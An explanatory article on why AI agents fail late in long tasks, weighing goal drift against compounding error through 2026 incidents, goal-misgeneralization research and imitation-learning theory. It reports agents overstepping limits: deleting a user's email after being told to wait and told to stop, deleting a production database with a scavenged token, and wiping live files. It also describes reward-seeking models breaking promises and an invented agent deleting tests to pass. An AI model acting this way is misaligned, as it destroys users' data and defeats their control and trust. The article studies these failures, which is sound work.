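# Goal drift or compounding error: why AI agents fail late in long tasks

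## Long agent episodes and how they end in damage

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Some runs end in damage, such as when the agent deletes data that the user had told it to leave alone. People explain damage late in a long run in two ways. Goal drift means that the objective behind the agent's actions changed during the run. Compounding error means that the objective stayed the same, but small mistakes led the agent into a situation its training had not prepared it for, and it acted badly there.

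A case from February 2026 shows how hard it can be to choose between goal drift and compounding error. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that she ran on a computer at home and directed by chat message. She asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and ended with "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduced this instruction on a software weblog, with a description of her screenshot. The agent started deleting. At 6:00 in the evening Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one under the comment "Nuclear option" and another under "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She could not stop it from her phone and ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. Windows Central's *Meta's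 safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the loss at hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* lists only a reported attempt to delete them.

Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks. She attributed the difference to her real inbox, which she said "was too huge and triggered compaction", the step in which the software around a model replaces older text with a shorter summary because the model's working text has nearly reached its size limit. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. The public evidence is her posts and screenshots, which do not show what the summary contained, so her diagnosis is unconfirmed.

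That explanation may well be right, but some details don't fit it easily. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent later wrote that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence, because a reproach from the user can put the rule back into the model's context, and the model then produces a plausible account of the past. Windows Central reported that Yue also told people she had earlier removed the standing instructions to "be proactive", might have missed one, and had not worked that part out. Losing one old instruction also does not by itself explain why the agent carried on through several new ones. The software may have held her messages back until the current batch of work was over, but the screenshots are not enough to tell.

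### What happens during a run

A language model takes in text and returns text, so it cannot delete anything on its own. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program called the harness lets a model act. The harness sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, such as a file editor or a command line. The model answers with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The harness executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next call. One of the calls in Yue's screenshot searched the inbox for up to twenty messages.

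A model's context is the text available to it when it chooses its next action. The context usually starts with a system prompt, which gives standing directions from the developer or the user, followed by the request, the tool calls so far and their results. The trajectory is the full record of one run's instructions, actions, results and any written reasoning. After compaction, the context may no longer contain everything in the trajectory. Yue's instruction is part of the trajectory of her run, but it is unclear whether it was still in the context at six o'clock. The horizon of a task is the number of steps it takes. Sorting the real inbox had a much longer horizon than sorting the test inbox.

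One more term, policy, does most of the work in the theory. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for a given history, and the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, fix that rule. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $c_t$ for the context at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $o_t$ for the result that comes back. A run is then a repetition of

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = U(c_t, a_t, o_t),$$

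where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $U$ is the harness's rule for updating the context. Most of the time $U$ simply appends the new action and result. At compaction it replaces older text.

The weights $\theta$ carry no index $t$ because they do not change during a run. If an agent asks for permission at step 10 but not at step 400, whatever has changed is in the context or the environment, and the environment affects the model only through the results in its context. Chance can also explain the difference, since the model usually draws its actions at random from the probabilities and an unlikely one can occur at any step. Goal drift within a run must therefore mean that the same policy, given a different context, produces actions that serve a different objective, not that training has given the model a new one.

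For the inbox, goal drift would mean that the agent's actions first served the objective Yue had set, to propose deletions and wait, and later served a different one, to empty the inbox of old mail. The comment about looping until everything old was gone fits that reading. Compounding error would mean that the agent made a smaller mistake while still doing the job as Yue had asked, perhaps taking a suggestion for an approval or misreading a search result. That mistake then left it with a muddled record of what she had agreed to, in a mailbox far larger than the test one, and worse mistakes followed.

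The command under "Nuclear option" spared any message on a "keep list", so part of the original job, sorting mail into what to keep and what to discard, was apparently still guiding the agent's actions. But the condition Yue had attached to that job was gone. Whether a lost condition counts as a changed goal or as a mistake with large consequences depends on how one defines drift.

### Other incidents of 2026

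On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its systems, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume in a single call that took nine seconds. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the hosting company Railway, confirms the command and the token. It adds that Railway's programming interface carried out such deletions immediately, although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them. At first, the latest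 backup Crane could find was three months old. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive later confirmed the data had been recovered.

The agent's reasons are much less certain. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This reply, which headlines called a confession, is text that a model generated after the event, and it has the same weakness as the OpenClaw reply. Taken at face value, it describes an agent that was still trying to get the staging environment working but had a false belief about what a command would do. Abdelwahab writes that an agent's interpretation of a task "can drift", but the agent described in the same post took a terrible step while trying to fix an ordinary problem. Neither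 account gives the length of the run before the deletion, and the nine seconds are the duration of the call, so PocketOS is not evidence of late failure.

The evidence for the loss of some 48,000 files in September is weaker because it comes from a single developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported it as an allegation. According to the fuller account in InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the coding agent Claude Code to copy certain files, correct and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. Ten of the eleven recovery tasks went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy containing 614 Windows folders that were actually links to the developer's live files, and the agent followed the links during the cleanup. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which roughly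 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 were live. It also deleted the stored contents of the project's Git repository, from which a developer would normally restore lost work. A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, attributes the deletion to a script the agent wrote, which did not recognise the links.

The damage came late in a series of eleven tasks, but the timing seems not to have mattered, and it is unclear whether all the tasks belonged to one session. A script that follows links into live files would have done the same harm if the rebuild had been the first task of the day. The agent then told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something. This is weak evidence that protecting the live files was still part of its goal.

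The Swedish television case probably does not belong in a list of agent failures, because there may never have been an agent. On 14 October the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into a server and that the agent had erased a fully edited season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but did not know of any AI involvement, as Örn (2026) noted the same day in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*. TV4's programme director then blamed a failed backup and the "human factor", but Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, thought this reply did not rule out AI. Five days after the first story, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement.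 TV4 conducted the investigation itself, but only anonymous claims contradict its finding. The lost edit and the delay of the premiere into 2027 are real.

### What a larger collection of reports contains

Zhong and colleagues did the first systematic study of how coding agents misuse file access. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were issues users had filed on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The team dropped duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the whole set, and reviewed its output. Their impact figures cover 207 reports, of which 158 are incidents with confirmed harm. The other 49 are exploits, in which someone demonstrated a working attack, so the figures are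 not purely a record of accidents.

Among the 207, overwriting was the most common kind of harm, at 44%. Deletion accounted for 39% and leaks of secrets, such as passwords and access keys, for 17%. Where a report made clear whether the user could recover, the loss was permanent in 40% of cases (total in 23%, partial in 17%), and recovery took substantial effort in a further 29%. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. This figure has the most bearing on compounding error, because an agent that does not register a mistake will build on it.

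Zhong and colleagues went back to all 290 reports to identify causes, allowing more than one per report. Failures of the harness contributed to 218 and failures of the model to 168. The most common label for model failures was "wrong goal", with 76 reports. It covers actions that did not match what the user wanted, such as deleting files after a request to archive them. An agent can make this error in its first action, whereas drift requires that it served the right goal earlier in the run, so these reports can't simply be counted as goal drift. The pattern that Yue described, in which an instruction dropped out of the context at compaction, appears in 28 reports, about one in ten. In 38 reports, the agent ignored an instruction that had not been lost in this way.

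The study cannot show whether damage tends to come late, because the researchers coded impact by operation, scope, agent reaction, user awareness and recovery, but not by the step at which the harm occurred. Many of their examples could have happened in a short run. One agent tried to delete a file named with a tilde, which also stands for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory instead. Another wiped a whole drive through a quoting error in one command. A short run could also have produced the error in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, where the agent mistook a home directory for a temporary backup.

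Public incidents are a biased sample. People post about a wiped drive but not about four uneventful hours, so the number of successful runs is unknown and a failure rate can't be calculated. Harm that nobody has noticed is also missing. A less obvious bias is that damage often ends the run, because the user stops the agent, as Yue did. The destructive action then comes near the end of the trajectory, whether the agent had taken five steps or five hundred.

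Even a real excess of accidents in long runs would not be enough to show goal drift or compounding error. Suppose every step carries the same one-in-a-thousand risk of a destructive action, with no drift and no compounding. The chance of at least one such action in $T$ steps is $1-(1-0.001)^T$, which is about 1% for a run of 10 steps and 39% for a run of 500. Long runs would have accidents far more often even though step 400 was as safe as step 4. Evidence for either explanation must first show that later steps are riskier than earlier ones for the same agent on comparable work.

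## What goal drift is and what resembles it

Whether Yue's agent changed its goal depends on what it means for a language model agent to have one. The agent has an instruction in its context, weights, and a series of actions, but the harness stores no variable called "goal". Researchers who study drift mostly infer the goal from the actions, an approach they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

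### Goals as predictions

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes several ways to predict what a thing will do. One is to use its physical makeup, as a cook does to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Another is to use its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. A third, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can still predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. For Dennett, a system really does have beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behavior reliably and in detail.

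One worry about this method is that it can be applied to anything. In Dennett's example, one could say that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to be at the center of the civilized world. This adds no predictive power, because the wish was chosen to fit behavior everyone already knew about. Similarly, when an agent deletes files by accident, one can always invent a goal that the deletion served. The explanation is useful only if it also predicts what the agent does next.

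In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. Their agents manage a simulated stock portfolio, and the experimenters infer an agent's goal from what it buys and sells. Arike and colleagues cite Dennett for this approach and make no claims about what goes on inside the models. They study only goals given in a prompt, not those a model may have picked up in training.

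### The objection from inner workings

The main objection is that a successful prediction is not evidence of an inner objective. The classic version, in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is about intelligence. Block argues that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in the information processing that makes behavior intelligent. Block's example is a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but has no intelligence. By the same reasoning, an agent's trades could fit the goal of maximizing profit even if nothing inside the model represents profit. The model might just be continuing a pattern of earlier trades. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a related criticism of research on AI scheming. In one of its examples, models could tell better than chance whether a transcript came from an evaluation, and the researchers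 called this "evaluation awareness", a mental term that the result hardly justifies.

One behaviorist reply, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, is that the flaw in Block's machine lies in its linguistic behavior, so nobody needs to open it up to find the flaw. Dennett's own reply is more useful for understanding drift. He separates the claim that there is a real pattern in the behavior from the claim that a matching pattern in the brain produces it, so one can doubt the second claim and still accept the first. A user whose inbox is being emptied by an agent has good reason to care about the pattern in the agent's behavior.

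That seems enough to define drift by behavior, but the worry remains. Block's two systems behave the same way in every possible situation, so the difference between them could never cause anyone to lose a file, but real agents are known to match only in the situations somebody has tried. Two of them may act alike for weeks on a test inbox, for different reasons, and then act differently on the real one.

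Some evidence now also comes from inside the models. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave an open coding model prompts that listed two to four small programming tasks, and looked for an internal signal of which task it would do next. They found one in the output of 122 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. When they copied this signal from a run in one programming language into a run in another, the model carried out the same task in the new language in up to 96% of cases. The signal lasted while the model wrote the code, which is odd because this kind of model has no memory that it can pass along indefinitely from word to word. They attribute this to the model continually rereading the task in the prompt and comparing it with the work done so far. When they changed what a broader set of 250 heads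 read in the task description, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time.

If goals work this way in long runs too, an agent repeatedly rebuilds its objective from its context, and drift would be an error in that rebuilding rather than the gradual decay of a stored objective. This is an extrapolation, because the study's prompts spelled out every sub-task and its programs were short.

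### An exact definition

Let $p(a \mid c, g)$ be the probability that an agent with this model's abilities would take action $a$ if it saw context $c$ and pursued goal $g$. For a stretch $W$ of a run, the goal that best predicts the agent's actions is

$$\hat g(W) = \arg\max_{g \in \mathcal G} \sum_{t \in W} \log p(a_t \mid c_t, g),$$

where $\mathcal G$ is a list of candidate goals that the observer draws up beforehand, to keep out goals like the lectern's. The sum is the logarithm of the probability that goal $g$ gives to all the actions in the stretch. Call the system goal, the objective given at the start, $g_0$. Goal drift between an early stretch $E$ and a late stretch $L$ then requires

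$$\hat g(E) = g_0 \quad\text{and}\quad \hat g(L) = g_1 \neq g_0.$$

This is necessary but not sufficient, and three more conditions must hold. The agent must still be competent late in the task, in the sense that its actions fit $g_1$ better than they fit aimless or broken behavior. The system goal must still be in the context. Finally, the growing history must have caused the change, meaning that a fresh copy of the agent, given the same late situation and instruction but not the hundreds of earlier steps, would serve $g_0$.

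A goal here means the whole assignment, including its stages. If an agent is told to raise money until the fund reaches a target and then cut emissions, it is still pursuing $g_0$ when it switches at the target. It drifts if it keeps raising money instead.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a difficulty for any definition of this kind. Winning a tennis match and winning it within a certain number of minutes are different goals, but a player who wins quickly achieves both. Goals can be split like this without end, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The problem is more manageable for drift, because the observer only needs to compare $g_0$ with a rival goal that calls for visibly different actions, as when one goal requires waiting for approval and the other requires deleting without it.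 When the two goals differ only slightly, the definition gives no clear answer. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person may also work about equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right.

### Competence as the working mark

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal test of competence. It compares a trajectory's probability under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward with its probability under a mixture of "devices", policies that don't optimize anything. The paper computes this in a small grid world. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for an agent with a command line and a thousand files, so an observer has to rely on a rougher sign, which is whether the agent is still good at something.

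*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the contrast in a simulated agent. In training, the agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent skillfully followed the new partner around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. There it failed at every goal one might ascribe to it, so a change of goal can't explain its behavior.

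An agent that gets stuck late in a long run might call tools that don't exist, or repeatedly edit a file and undo the edit. An agent whose goal has drifted picks suitable tools and gets past obstacles, but accomplishes the wrong thing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a practical reason to distinguish these failures. A better model of the world makes an incompetent agent less clumsy, but it can make an agent with a wrong goal more effective at pursuing it.

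Competence is unreliable evidence of drift when the outcome takes no skill. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, so wandering at random looks the same as seeking the hole. Deletion often takes just as little skill. The PocketOS agent destroyed a database with a single call, and its success is hardly a sign that it was competently pursuing a goal. Steering a portfolio toward the wrong stocks over many quarters is much better evidence, because it takes a series of well-chosen trades.

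Partial competence is harder to interpret. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which some models recognized the correct goal and put each new budget into the right stocks, but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as a form of drift, because the prompt required the agent to use the whole budget and the same models had recovered fully in other settings. The models may also have kept the goal but failed to carry it out. Researchers can reduce this doubt by measuring ability separately on short tasks, then asking how much of it the agent applies to the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites work in which this kind of measure gave different results from plain performance. But abilities can decline as the context fills up. An agent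 may drift and become clumsy in the same run, so an observer who relies on skill to identify drift would miss it.

### A wrong goal from the start

Some agents have the wrong goal all along, and it shows only when the situation changes. Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally. They originally called it "objective robustness failure" and later adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues. In their best-known experiment, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran capably to the end. Running right had earned the same reward as seeking the coin, so nothing in training had favored the intended goal. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training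 levels greatly improved the result.

Shah and colleagues define the failure without requiring any inner representation of a goal. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behavior there must fit some other goal. One of their examples could easily be mistaken for drift. In a grid world, an agent earns points for collecting apples and loses them when monsters catch it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. When the researchers ran it for 200 steps, the monsters were often all dead after the early part of the run, but the agent kept collecting the now useless shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

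The agent's preferences stayed the same while the monsters disappeared, so someone who saw only the scores would see sensible behavior early in the episode and a strange attachment to shields later. A fresh copy in a world without monsters would presumably collect too many shields from its first step. The definition's condition about a fresh copy is meant to identify such cases.

### A wish to please the grader

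The wrong goal can also be a general one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking models, which adjust their behavior to what they believe their grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores their output. A reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends.

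To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents to change what it believed. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, it was the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when trained to believe that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when trained to believe that it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

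A goal like this can produce a sudden change in behavior in the middle of a run. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript, which they picked for effect, in which a model added irrelevant text processing to its code because a grading script in its working folder checked for it. Suppose an agent finds such a script at step 200. Until then it has done what the user asked because that was its best guess at what would score well, and from then on it writes code to satisfy the script. Its actions change because it has learned something, but its goal stays the same. Some reward-seekers may want approval only as a means, for instance to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues don't try to separate these from models that want approval for its own sake, and the distinction doesn't matter for drift as long as the aim stays fixed.

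### Unclear and missing instructions

Anyone measuring drift has to decide what the instruction meant, and the agent may have read it differently from the start. Menon and colleagues noticed that some agents' messages agreed with the system goal while their portfolios didn't quite match it. The prompt had not stated that the agents should use the entire budget, including the stocks they already held. When the researchers added this, GPT-5-mini went from imperfect to consistent adherence, while most other models changed little. Menon and colleagues also consider it possible that a model resolves an ambiguity in favor of what it already prefers. Either way, an agent that understood the task in the same odd way at step 1 and at step 30 has not drifted.

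An instruction can also drop out of the context, as Yue believed hers did at compaction. This case is the hardest to tell from drift by watching the agent, because its actions serve the system goal early on and something else later, and it may be as skilful as ever. The definition excludes it because the agent is still following the instructions it has. On the account of Sen Sharma and colleagues, the model has nothing left to re-read. If Yue's diagnosis is right, the first deletions in her inbox were not drift. That reasoning doesn't cover deletions the agent chose after she told it to stop, provided her messages reached the model while it was still choosing new commands.

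### When a means becomes an end

One proposed route to goal drift is what Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, call "intrinsification", the process by which something wanted as a means becomes wanted for itself. For example, people first want money for what it buys, but having it coincides so often with getting what they want that many come to want more even with nothing to spend it on. Hendrycks and colleagues see a parallel in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat whatever has earned reward. If some condition regularly accompanies success, a model might come to seek that condition.

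They call this part of their survey speculative and note that it requires agents that keep adapting after training. An agent whose weights stay fixed during a run can't come to value money in this way. A similar change can happen in training, as another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments shows. An agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. Keys were scarce in training. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worthless. The wrong goal was already fixed by the time of the test, so this is a case of misgeneralization.

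Arike and colleagues apply the term to something that can happen within a single run. They tell an agent to set aside its original objective for a while and pursue another as a step toward it, then check whether the agent returns to the original on time. If it doesn't, its long record of actions toward the temporary objective has apparently outweighed the original instruction, which is still in its context. This fits the definition of drift, even though the model's weights don't need to change.

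### Three invented cases

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program until it passes its tests, and forbids it to alter the tests. For 299 steps the agent fixes each bug in an attempt or two. At step 300 it reaches its first difficult bug. It deletes the failing tests, changes the settings so that no errors are reported, and does the same when the next test fails. The prohibition is still in the context. Fresh copies of the agent, given the same code and instruction, keep working on the bug or report that they can't fix it. This is goal drift, because the goal of a clean test report now predicts the agent's actions better than the goal of a working program does, and the agent pursues that new goal competently.

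The second agent produces an identical trajectory, including the deletion of the tests at step 300. But when fresh copies of it meet the stubborn bug at step 3, they delete the tests there too. The agent aimed for a clean report from the start, and for 299 steps the bugs were easy enough that fixing them honestly was the simplest way to get one. Its goal may come from training that rewarded passing tests, or from a wish to please a grader. Inspecting the single trajectory could not distinguish this agent from the first, because they differ in what they would have done in other situations.

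The third agent has to clear out a temporary folder, but it misreads a path and deletes the folder next to it, which holds the user's work. The original goal, combined with the agent's false belief about which folder was which, still predicts this action. The goal also predicts that the agent will stop or try to restore the files when it sees the mistake.

Appeals to false belief need limits, because they could also explain away the first case: that agent may have merely thought the tests were obsolete. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an observer can be fairly sure of an animal's drives and work out its beliefs from its behavior, whereas a language model's drives and beliefs are both uncertain. Dennett's account partly solves this problem. On his account, a false belief starts with a misperception or a bad source and grows among beliefs that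 are mostly true. The trajectory should therefore show what led the agent to misread the path, such as a listing with two similar names. If nothing in the first agent's trajectory suggests that the tests were out of date, we have no more reason to attribute that belief to the agent than to attribute a wish to stay put to the lectern.

The misreading in the third case is an error, but it counts as compounding error only if earlier mistakes made it more likely or made its consequences worse. That would probably be true of an agent that had already created three stray folders with nearly the same name.

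## Compounding error in the theory of imitation learning

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs by example ran into compounding error long before language agents existed. They have worked out how fast the error can grow with the length of a task, and their results range from no growth to exponential growth, depending on the conditions.

### Copying an expert

Imitation learning trains a policy from recordings of an expert doing a task. The simplest method, behavior cloning, treats each recorded step as a separate example and trains the policy to predict the expert's action from the situation. A driving program, for example, gets thousands of camera images, each paired with what the human driver did at that moment. Training adjusts the program to match the driver's actions as often as possible.

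The same approach works well for a program that sorts photographs, since a mistake about one photograph has no effect on the next. But when a driving program steers slightly too far to the left, its next image comes from a car in that position. If the human driver never went there, no recording shows how to steer back. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how errors can then compound. The policy's own actions take it to states that the expert rarely or never visited, where it is less accurate and so deviates further. The mismatch between the expert's states and the policy's is called covariate shift. It is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the situations in a policy's training and those it meets later.

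*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives an example closer to a language agent, because the policy's input includes its own past actions. A human driver who is braking is nearly always still braking a moment later, so the previous action in the recordings predicts the current one almost perfectly, and a cloned policy learns to rely on it. The policy scores very well on held-out recordings. On the road, however, it brakes once by mistake, which leads it to brake again, and it keeps braking. Earlier researchers attributed this to confusion about cause and effect. Spencer and colleagues argue that it is ordinary covariate shift, made worse by reliance on the previous action, which is a very good predictor only while the expert is driving.

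### The squared bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the extra cost of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose a task takes $H$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the cloned policy would choose a different action from the expert at step $t$ if the expert had taken all the earlier steps, and let $e$ be the average of $e_t$ over the $H$ steps. An engineer can estimate $e$ from recordings of the expert held out from training.

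The proof follows a run up to the first mistake. Picture the policy and the expert starting in the same situation and having the same luck. Until they first disagree, they are in the same situation at every step, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at step $i$ is at most $e_i$. The chance that they have disagreed at least once by step $t$ is then at most $e_1 + \dots + e_t$, which is at most $eH$. Before the first disagreement, the policy costs exactly as much as the expert. After it, the policy may be in situations that the recordings don't cover, so the proof assumes the worst, an extra cost of 1 at every step. If $J(\hat\pi)$ is the expected total cost of the cloned policy and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert, then

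$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \left(e_1 + \dots + e_t\right) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} eH \;=\; eH^2.$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps at which a mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil. The extra cost cannot exceed $H$, so the bound is uninformative once $eH$ reaches 1.

### A task of a hundred steps

If a policy disagrees with the expert once in a thousand steps, so that $e = 0.001$, and a task has $H = 100$ steps, the bound allows the policy to lose up to $0.001 \times 100^2 = 10$ more steps than the expert on average. The bound has to be that high to cover a policy whose errors all come at the start. An average error rate of 0.001 over a hundred steps could mean a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and none afterwards, in which case one run in ten loses all hundred steps.

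Ross and Bagnell's example showing that the bound is tight fits this pattern. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives its cost as $(1-eH)J(\pi^*) + eH^2$, where the second term corresponds to an $eH$ chance of losing $H$ steps.

If the risk is the same at every step, the expected loss is about half as large. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add it up according to when the first mistake happens. That is step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$, and if the policy never finds its way back, it loses the remaining $H-t+1$ steps:

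$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} e(1-e)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\approx\; \frac{eH^2}{2} \quad \text{when } eH \text{ is small.}$$

For the hundred-step task, the sum is 4.9, which is the expected number of steps lost per run. Now suppose the policy gets back on track two steps after any mistake. It makes $eH = 0.1$ mistakes per run on average and loses two steps to each, so the expected loss is 0.2 steps.

| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one mistake without recovery | Expected costly steps, no recovery | Expected costly steps, recovery in two steps |
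|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 2 |

The runs are more uneven than the averages suggest. Without recovery, about 90% of the hundred-step runs contain no mistakes, and the rest lose 51 steps on average. A user would see an agent that usually works perfectly but occasionally spends about half a session making things worse.

Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) that resembles text generation. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, with error rate $e$, and then has to work from its own predictions instead. Kääriäinen's formula is for sequences made up of two symbols, where an error flips everything that follows until a second error flips it back. With the numbers above, the formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes in a hundred items, compared with 0.1 if somebody corrected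 each item before the program predicted the next.

The squared growth also depends on how one counts the cost. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the proof to tasks that have a single cost of 0 or 1 at the last step. The number of spoiled steps no longer matters, and the bound falls to $eH$. In the example, the policy fails at most 10% more often than the expert, whether or not it can recover. At a fixed $e$, an evaluator who records only whether each run passed would therefore never see squared growth, because the limit on extra failures grows only in proportion to the task's length. A constant risk per step produces much the same pattern.

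### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

A cloned policy learns nothing about recovery if the expert never needs to recover. Ross and colleagues solve this by asking the expert what to do in situations the learner has brought about. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), works as follows.

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and record the situations it gets into.
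3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the driving example, the human looks at images from a car heading for the ditch and says how to steer, while the program keeps driving. The algorithm also allows the expert to take control for some fraction of the steps while the program is still poor. Ross and colleagues report that letting the expert take control only in the first round often works best. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert.

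The guarantee for DAgger is

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u\,H\,e' + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with $H$. The error rate $e'$ is that of the best available policy on the situations that came up in all the rounds, so it is an error rate on the learners' situations, not the expert's. The number $u$ is the price of a single mistake: the most that the expected total cost can rise if the policy takes one wrong action, at any point it can reach, and the expert then finishes the task. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to $uH$, and this version of the theorem assumes unlimited data in each round.

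The linear growth follows from comparing runs in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert does the rest. As $t$ goes from $0$ to $H$, the run changes from all expert to all learner. Each increase gives the learner one more step, which matters only if the two would have acted differently there, and then it adds at most $u$ to the loss. Together, the $H$ increases add at most $u$ times $H$ times the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to.

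The bound now depends on $u$, and the condition that $u$ be small is called recoverability. If an expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant. With $u = 2$ and an error rate of 0.001 in the learner's own situations, the main term is 0.2, as in the example. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $H$. The bound is then quadratic again, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that training on the learner's situations may not help.

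So recovery requires an environment that allows it and a policy that can carry it out. The number $u$ measures only whether an expert could still save the run. A cloned driver may end up in a ditch that any human would have avoided with a small steering correction. DAgger fixes that kind of failure, but it can't restore a deleted file that had no other copy. In the PocketOS case, the damage from the agent's single command depended mostly on whether the hosting company could recover the data.

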